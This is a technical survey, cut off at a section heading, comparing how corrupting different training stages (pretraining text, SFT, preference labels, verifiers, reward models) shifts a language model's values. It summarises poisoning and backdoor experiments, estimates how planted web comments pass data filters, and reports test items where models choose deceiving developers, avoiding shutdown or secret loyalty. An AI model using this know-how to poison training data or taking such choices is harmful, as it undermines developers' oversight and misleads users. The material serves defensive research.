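# Which parts of a language model's training pipeline change its values most when corrupted

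## The parts of a training pipeline and how to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers make one in a sequence of stages, called the training pipeline. Each stage uses its own materials, such as web pages, example conversations, judgements that one answer is better than another, programs that check answers, or text from other models. The model learns skills, facts and values from these materials. "Values" here means only what the model tends to favour or do across many situations, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or takes a side on immigration.

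A pipeline component is anything that goes into training or guides it. Corruption is any unintended change to a component, whether made by an attacker or by mistake. Developers cannot guard every component equally well, so it matters which ones would change the finished model's values most if corrupted. No study has yet corrupted all of them under one protocol. Existing experiments each cover one or two stages, and they use different models and measures.

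### The stages and what feeds them

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data and code for every training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Few developers disclose as much. The sizes below are for the version that reasons before it answers. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Stage | Amount in Olmo 3 | Main components | Who can write to them |
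|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens, 3.87 billion documents | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, the filters that select them | Anyone who publishes online; staff who run the filters |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Selected web text, synthetic text | The same public; makers of the data-writing models; staff who prompt them |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.27 million conversations | Prompts from public datasets, responses from other models | Chatbot users, dataset publishers, makers of those models |
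| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of responses | Responses from a strong and a weak model | Dataset publishers, makers of both models, staff |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Reference answers, test programs, a judge model | Dataset publishers, staff who write reward code, makers of the judge |

In pretraining, the model learns to predict general text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, so anyone with a website can contribute. The Olmo team discarded most of the 252.6 billion web documents it began with. Filtering out spam, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The score affects how often the model sees a page. In one example the team gives, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the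 top 5% appear seven times. A fault in this small classifier would therefore affect billions of pages.

Text that bears directly on values can enter as early as pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens. The added data included multiple-choice questions about moral situations, and a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote out the reasoning for the answers.

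Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses selected or synthetic documents. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining data is synthetic. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions, so Reddit's users, OpenAI and the staff who wrote the prompt all influenced the result. The size of this stage varies widely between developers. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 1 trillion tokens for both Apple's foundation model and NVIDIA's older Nemotron-4. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, a small open model, against 8 trillion in pretraining. Everything after midtraining is called post-training, and it makes up less than 1% of the tokens in both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, according to the same paper's figures.

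Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. People used to write these conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used a team of about 40 contractors and some 13,000 SFT prompts. For Olmo 3, other models wrote most of the responses, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered the chat and safety prompts. Olmo 3's three safety datasets hold about 90,000 examples, 4% of the total. The Olmo 3 team also discarded examples whose reasoning showed too much of what it calls Chinese political values, which suggests that a model that writes training data can pass on its values as well as its skills.

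Preference training teaches the model to favour one response over another. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote each preferred response and a model with 0.6 billion wrote each rejected one. The labels depended only on which model wrote the response, so nobody judged the pairs individually.

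In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and receives a reward for each from a verifier, a program or model that checks answers. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test programs, many of them written by another model. For open conversation, a judge model gives a score between 0 and 1. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mixes verifiers and learned reward models in one run and routes each sample to the matching scorer, so the routing rule is also a component of the pipeline. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* adds a last step in which more than ten specialised teacher models guide the final model token by token.

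Some components are used in more than one stage. A constitution, or model spec, states how a model should behave, and developers derive example conversations, labels or rewards from it. Labelling instructions did a similar job earlier, and their wording can affect every label made under them. InstructGPT's developers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

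### Where a wrong label or reward enters

The experiments repeatedly use two methods of preference training, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics of both. The data $D$ consist of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the response that lost.

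Training with PPO first needs a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives a response a score. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability that $y_w$ wins. The language model then trains against those scores:

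$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

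A swapped label enters only the first formula. It changes the reward model directly, and affects the language model only through the scores given to responses that the language model samples. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum of the second formula, the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$. A score that is too high by $\delta$ therefore multiplies the odds of that response, against a correctly scored one, by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, which is about 148 when $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. This matters a lot for a response the SFT model gives one time in a hundred and very little for one it gives one time in a billion, so the effect of a wrong reward depends on what earlier stages taught.

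DPO drops the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It gives each response an implicit score, which is positive if the model is more likely to give that response than the reference model is:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with implicit scores in place of rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

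The other symbols mean the same as before, though $\beta$ is now part of the score. Every training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, so a swapped label directly pushes the model towards the worse response.

The steps also differ in strength. Each pair has a weight, $\sigma$ of the loser's implicit score minus the winner's, which is large when the model scores the loser above the winner. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half. Suppose the model has since learned to score the better response 2 points higher. A correct label on that pair now gives a weight of 0.12, and a swapped label gives 0.88, about seven times as much. Correct labels normally prevail because there are more of them, but as training goes on, each swapped label has a stronger effect than each correct one.

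Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses no preference labels. Olmo 3's method samples a group of responses to each prompt and credits each response with its reward minus the group's average. If all four answers in a group are wrong and a faulty verifier accepts one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the accepted answer gets a credit of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If the verifier accepts all four, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The model therefore learns from a verifier's errors only when they favour some responses over others. Olmo 3's method also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Ettinger and colleagues report no instability from doing so. Leaving it out speeds up learning when the verifier is accurate, but it also removes a restraint on how far a faulty verifier can move the model.

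### What counts as a change of values

Researchers infer a model's values from its answers and actions over many prompts, because nobody can read them from its parameters. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. A change in values is then a difference on such a measure between a model trained with the corruption and one trained without it.

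A broad change of this kind appears on ordinary prompts, while a backdoor appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers score backdoors by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A backdoored model can score nearly 100% and still answer every ordinary question as a clean model would. It would therefore be meaningless to rank an attack success rate of 90% against a 10-point change in opinion, because they have no common unit.

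A loss of capability can be mistaken for a change of values. A model that has become worse at reading may comply with a harmful request because it misses the harm. Bhatia and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on their fine-tuned models to rule this out, and saw no decline.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) draw similar lines in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems. They call attacks that make a model less capable "sabotage". "Subversion" covers systematic political bias, backdoors, and "secret loyalties", in which a model would work for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They consider political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That seems right for topics evaluators already test, but a slight bias on an untested topic could go unnoticed for a long time, and it would reach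 every user who asked about that topic.

### Tampering and error

An attacker and a tired contractor can put the same wrong label into a dataset. Attacks differ from mistakes in which labels are wrong and whether anyone is trying to hide them.

Random labelling errors are common, but they are spread thinly across topics. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each pair had one right answer and all disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, since people also differ in taste, but developers clearly train useful models on fairly noisy labels. Someone tampering with the labels can do more damage with fewer errors by choosing where they fall. Suppose a set of 10,000 correctly labelled preference pairs includes 1,000 about medical advice. Swapping 1,000 labels at random makes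 about 10% of the labels wrong on each topic. Swapping the 1,000 medical labels instead produces the same overall error rate but reverses what the model learns about medicine.

Systematic error can have the same effect on training as a deliberate attack. In Olmo 3's preference data, any habit that the large model had and the small one lacked would appear in the preferred response in nearly all 200,000 pairs.

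Intention matters more for detection. A spot check finds careless mistakes because nobody has disguised them. One measure in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) is whether an attack is "clean label", meaning that a human checker would judge each altered item's label correct. Checking items one at a time would not find such an attack. Fendley and colleagues also note that nearly all published attacks insert or replace text, and that few researchers have studied deletion. Accidental deletion is easy to imagine, since pretraining filters remove billions of documents.

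### Five measures, and a toy example

Fendley and colleagues list success rate, efficiency, persistence and stealthiness among the ways to score a poisoning attack. We can rank components by these four measures, adapted to cover errors as well as attacks, and by a fifth, access.

- The size of the shift is the gap on a measure of values between the corrupted model and a clean one.
- The shift per unit of corruption is that gap divided by the number of corrupted items, or by their share of the component.
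- Persistence is how much of the gap survives later, clean stages. If 10 points after SFT shrink to 4 in the finished model, persistence is 40%.
- Difficulty of detection is how likely the corruption is to get past checks on the data and on the model.
- Ease of access is how many people can write to the component, and at what cost.

Experiments can measure the first three, but the other two depend on a developer's own procedures and can change from month to month even if the model does not. Papers also use terms inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data.

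Choosing whether to measure corruption by number of items or by share causes the most trouble, because the components differ so much in size. In Olmo 3, 0.1% of the pretraining data is 3.87 million documents, while 0.1% of the preference data is 200 pairs. Even within a single stage, the share depends on the denominator. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure their SFT poison as a share of the refusal examples, which make up 4,500 of the 24,500 examples in the set. A 2% rate is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set.

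The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe two experiments on the same imaginary model, one on its pretraining documents and one on its preference labels.

| Invented figures | Pretraining documents | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the component | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Corrupted items | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrupted share | 0.001% | 1% |
| Shift in the finished model | 4 points | 8 points |
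| Shift per 1,000 corrupted items | 0.4 points | 8 points |
| Shift per 0.001% of the component | 4 points | 0.008 points |

The preference labels are 20 times as sensitive as the pretraining documents per item, but the pretraining documents are 500 times as sensitive per share of the data. Both ratios come from the same two experiments, so a paper that reported only one would appear to show which component is more dangerous. Dividing the shift by the dose also assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the dose. This cannot hold for long on a scale that ends at 100, so the ratios mean little far from the doses tested.

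Whether to count corrupted items or measure their share of the dataset depends on the threat. An outsider has to plant every document, so the number of items is the natural measure of the effort required. A careless labeller or a faulty filter goes wrong at a certain rate, however large the dataset, so the share is usually the better measure for error. Neither measure fits reward code or constitutions well. They aren't divided into items as a dataset is, and a single wrong line can affect every response the code scores or every example a model writes from the constitution.

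## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Testing a change to the pretraining text usually requires training a new model from scratch, so researchers use small models and tend to train each version only once. But they can train two models on text that differs only in a chosen set of documents, and then attribute a large difference in behaviour to those documents.

### Documents about how AI behaves

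The web has a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which it turns on people and research papers on how it might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model acts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

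The baseline model was trained on the unmodified text. The filtered model's training data left out every document that matched a list of AI-related terms, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI always behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and always badly in the other's.

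The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an acceptable action and a misaligned one, meaning an action against the developers' intentions, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents cover the situations in the 2,671 article questions but none of those in the 1,503 textbook questions, so the textbook questions show whether an effect spreads to new situations.

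| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

These rates were measured before post-training. The good examples had a large effect that carried over fully to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the baseline was closer to chance than to consistently choosing the hostile option.

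If a developer relies on good examples, losing them could do more harm than adding some bad ones. Removing the good documents would raise this model's rate from 9% back to 45%, while adding bad documents to the ordinary text raised the rate by only 6 points. The filter also matters, since a blunt list of search terms changed the result by 14 points.

The effect may be fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind, loyal AI companions, which worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation being tested. The good examples barely changed the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. One model wrote both sets of questions, on similar themes, so the textbook questions don't test whether the effect extends to very different questions.

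### What remained after post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs, both modelled on Olmo 3's recipe. The team also made versions that received the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining or in an extra 1 billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of them synthetic. Both late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received such documents throughout.

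| Synthetic documents | When added | Misaligned choices before post-training | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad examples | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
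| Good examples | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The table covers the article questions without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The pattern is the same on the textbook questions after post-training. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 29.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the model given bad examples throughout, 37.9% for the model given them in midtraining and 39.0% for the model given them after midtraining.

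Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect, although there were only an eleventh as many. Recency probably explains part of this, since a model is more likely to lose what it learned if it trains on more text afterwards. Misalignment rates settled early in midtraining, so even fewer documents might have had the same effect.

The model with bad examples throughout ended up 8 points better than the baseline, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model with plenty of experience of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But bad examples added late did not help post-training in this way, so the explanation would also have to account for why timing or quantity matters. The model given them throughout had already behaved oddly before post-training, when its misalignment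 rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining even though the share of bad documents stayed the same. The team found no obvious error in the set-up. With only one training run, the result is weak evidence that early bad text is harmless, and even weaker evidence that it is useful.

The late bad examples are the clearest case of lasting harm. Those added in midtraining raised the rate by 22.5 points before post-training and 9.7 points after it, a persistence of 43%. Persistence was 38% for those added after midtraining. Both numbers depend on the prompt. When the system prompt told the finished models that they were AI assistants, the baseline's rate rose to 41.0%, and the excess from late bad examples shrank to about 6 points. Even so, documents making up about 0.1% of all the text before post-training measurably changed the finished model.

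Commercial post-training might remove more of this effect. The study's post-training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiers or training on a constitution. Its safety examples mostly concern users' harmful requests, whereas the test covers the AI's own conduct, which may be why the rate for the model trained on good examples throughout rose from 9.2% to 13.2% after post-training. Olmo 3's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained without the synthetic documents, scored 15.2% on the same test, so a different pipeline can reach a nearly as low rate without them.

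The runs were not repeated because each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000. Some of the smaller differences could also come from the order of the data, because the baseline reused an existing pretrained model while the models given documents throughout training learned from reshuffled text.

### Equal amounts, early and late

Tice and colleagues changed timing and quantity together. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) held the quantity fixed. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents, in which an assistant reflects on the preceding passage in light of a written set of principles. The comments totaled 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the data. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only during midtraining. Both then had the same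 SFT.

The early comments changed values more. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. The late comments did not change which values the larger model ranked highest. However, they worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, so testing only refusals would have missed the effect of timing on values.

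This conflicts less with *Alignment Pretraining* than it first appears to. Minder and colleagues measured their models after SFT. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, good examples throughout pretraining also gave the lowest rate after post-training, and the advantage of late documents was clearest before post-training. Only the results for bad examples do not fit this pattern, and Minder and colleagues did not test bad examples.

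The early advantage on dilemmas depended on the SFT responses being in the same voice as the comments, and it mostly disappeared with ordinary SFT responses. A tendency learned in pretraining may therefore stay hidden until later data happens to connect it with the assistant.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also suggests that a test given straight after post-training could miss a weakness that comes from pretraining. It used artificial data in which each task had a desired and an undesired variant. The researchers varied the share of the undesired variant in pretraining, trained the model on the desired one, and then retrained it on the undesired one in a narrow area. With more of the undesired variant in pretraining, the bad behaviour spread further into other tasks, and the spread relative to the change on the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Nobody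 has repeated the experiment in natural language, which the paper says would be too expensive.

### Opinions planted in public comments

These experiments put synthetic documents straight into the dataset, but an outsider would have to get text onto the web and through the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments on public web pages would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with test ones in stored copies of such pages. About 72% of the test comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed Olmo 3's public filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that a comment would get through on 0.13% of all pages.

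At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is about the number that has been enough for a backdoor in some experiments. The 0.13% is a share of pages and can't be read as a share of training tokens, because a comment is only a small part of a page. The same method gave a very different result for adverts, whose text does not appear in the stored pages.

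Graf and colleagues then trained models to test the effect of such text. The passages favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry, the researchers added 40 short passages to the pretraining data and repeated them to make up a chosen share of the tokens. They used 20 new question-and-answer pairs per rivalry to measure how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. SFT used safety and chat conversations without any planted passages. The table gives the rise in how often models preferred the promoted company's answer, compared with a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

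| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens, before SFT | 0.01%, before SFT | 0.1%, before SFT | 0.001%, after SFT | 0.01%, after SFT | 0.1%, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

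In this experiment, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift before SFT much better than their share of the training text does. At the lowest share, larger models shifted more before SFT, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. Most of the difference disappears when the models are compared at similar numbers of planted tokens. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. Roughly 2.6 million and 2.8 million moved the same two models by 18.6 and 17.6 points. These results suggest that a huge dataset may not dilute a small attack.

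After SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the 0.1% rate, but the two largest kept 4% and 14%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold difference in dose had no clear effect on the remaining shift. With 20 test pairs per rivalry, remaining shifts of 2 or 3 points could be noise. Passages without question-and-answer labels would be harder to filter out, but they left no measurable shift in the largest model after SFT.

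This decline may not hold for commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger and train on far more text. A mild preference between car makers may also be easier to remove than other planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which behaviours planted in pretraining survived both SFT and DPO. It also notes that attacks on later stages need access that ordinary web users lack.

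### Whether pretrained tendencies return

If post-training only covers up what a model learned in pretraining, further training might uncover it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into "resistance" and "rebound". Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster when later training pushes the other way.

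Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Let $|D_1|$ be the size of the pretraining data and $|D_2|$ the size of the alignment data. When a small third dataset disturbs the model, its fit to both gets worse, but at different rates:

$$\frac{\text{rate of loss on alignment data}}{\text{rate of loss on pretraining data}} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

The formula holds up to a constant factor. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, so by this formula the behaviour their models learned in SFT should wear away on the order of 140 times as fast as the behaviour learned in pretraining.

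To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during SFT. They trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. The later versions had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is only modest evidence of a pull from pretraining. The later versions had already learned from the data that produced the earlier ones, so their lower loss is not surprising.

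The rebound experiments are more direct. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 0.5-billion-parameter one, and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had more pretraining. The team did not test the theory over a full training run because of the cost.

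A later theory gives pretraining a less special role. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the chance of an acceptable answer changes with each SFT step. One term comes from the new training data. The other, the rebound, comes from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version of their formula, it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a\,C_{+} + (1-a)\,C_{-}.$$

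Here $a$ is the current probability of an acceptable answer. $C_+$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the answer turns out to be acceptable, and $C_-$ is the same for unacceptable answers. Each is 1 if the model always picks the same token and smaller if its choices vary. If both are 0.5, a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.4, and one that gives them 10% of the time has a rebound of +0.4. Bad behaviour should therefore be as reversible as good behaviour, and either should be easier to reverse if it came from narrow, repetitive data. Huang and colleagues saw such reversals in experiments on safety, sentiment and broad misalignment caused by narrow training. They also found that a model realigns faster the second time.

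*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that training examples differ in how much reversion they cause, so the content of later data matters as well as its amount. When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 1.86 million harmless conversations, mostly multiple-choice questions and programming, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. This is compatible with Ji and colleagues' result, because they used data that directly opposed the earlier training. Such data can quickly bring back what post-training removed, but ordinary extra training does not necessarily do so.

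Elasticity also fits the fading of the planted opinions. According to the compression theory, a dataset's lasting influence on the model is proportional to its size, and a few planted passages are a very small dataset compared with the web text as a whole. If the theory is right, broad influences on pretraining, such as a filter that tilts the whole mixture, are the hardest to undo later, and small insertions are easier to remove.

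### A second route, through the reward model

Pretraining can also affect values indirectly, through the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model to output a score, so any leanings in the original model may carry over into the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama language models and the rest from Google's Gemma models.

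The team asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 variations and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

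The same split exists in the language models underneath, including the versions without any post-training. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues gave each word the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the word's probability as an answer from Gemma and $q$ its probability from Llama. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever say. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two families' instruction-tuned models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

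More preference data can reduce the leaning but may not remove it. The team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. When the team varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data made the gap smaller, and around 100,000 were needed to bring the two models close together. That is fewer than half of the roughly 270,000 pairs that Tice and colleagues used for DPO, so normal amounts of data might be enough to correct this particular leaning. However, reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 preferences. A pair of reward models from another group kept a large gap after more than 630,000, but their training method is designed to preserve features of the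 original language model.

For PPO, this means that a leaning from pretraining can affect the result twice, through the SFT model and through the reward model. The optimal model from the previous section weights each response by its probability under the SFT model and by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose a leaning doubles the odds of some answer in the SFT model and also adds 0.1 to the answer's reward. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward multiplies the odds by another 2.7, for a total of about 5.4. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model cannot correct this, because the SFT model has the same leaning. DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids the second effect.

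These numbers are only an illustration, since the team did not train language models against the reward models it studied. Single-word answers are also a narrow test, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. The team did not change any pretraining text, and Llama and Gemma differ in their data, design and post-training. The study therefore shows that leanings pass from a language model to a reward model, but not which documents caused them. Building reward models from the pretrained models of Tice and colleagues would fill much of this gap.

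### What theory predicts about small doses

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how quickly a model gets worse as the poisoned share of its pretraining data, $\varepsilon$, increases. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. They pretrained small models on text with random corruption and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly follows a power law:

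$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is odd, because a simple argument predicts $a=2$. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the clean model and $\theta_\varepsilon$ those of the poisoned one. If the training loss changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$, then

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,$$

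where $g$ is the difference between the poisoned and clean data in the direction they push the parameters, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around $\theta_0$. The parameters move in proportion to the dose. But $\theta_0$ is the lowest point of the clean loss, where the surface is flat, so a small move of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss only by something proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

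Halder and colleagues prove that other exponents need something that is not smooth, and they solve a simplified model that has it. In this model, rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects against poison but discards some of that information, and the best balance depends on the dose. The exponent depends on how much data there is and on how heavy the tail of rare examples is, measured by $q$. It is $2-2/q$ with plentiful data and $q/(q+2)$ when data and parameters grow together. Small doses can therefore do more damage than they would under the smooth theory. For $q=4$, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.67, so cutting the poison tenfold would cut the damage by a factor of 32 or only 4.6, compared with 100 under the smooth theory.

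All of this concerns the quality of prediction. Halder and colleagues state that they do not measure targeted behaviour, so the theory cannot say how far a given dose would move a model's values. The smooth argument does suggest why the two could come apart. Let $v(\theta)$ be some measure of values, such as the share of misaligned choices. The clean model is at the lowest point of the loss but not, in general, at a peak or trough of $v$, so

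$$v(\theta_\varepsilon)-v(\theta_0)\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla v(\theta_0)^{\top}H^{-1}g,$$

where $\nabla v$ is the slope of $v$. The shift in values is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the rise in loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. As the dose shrinks, the loss returns to normal sooner than the values do, and a developer who monitored only the loss could miss the poison. The straight-line relation can hold only for small doses. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Graf and colleagues, a hundred times as many planted tokens did not even double the shift before SFT, from 11.2 to 19.0 points.

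## Experiments that compare fine-tuning with preference training

Several studies measure how much each stage of post-training changes a model's values without corruption, which is indirect evidence of what corruption could do. If good data in a stage change values a lot, bad data in that stage probably could too. But a small effect does not show that corrupting the stage would also have a small effect, because the stage's usual data may have little to do with values.

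### How SFT sets a model's stances

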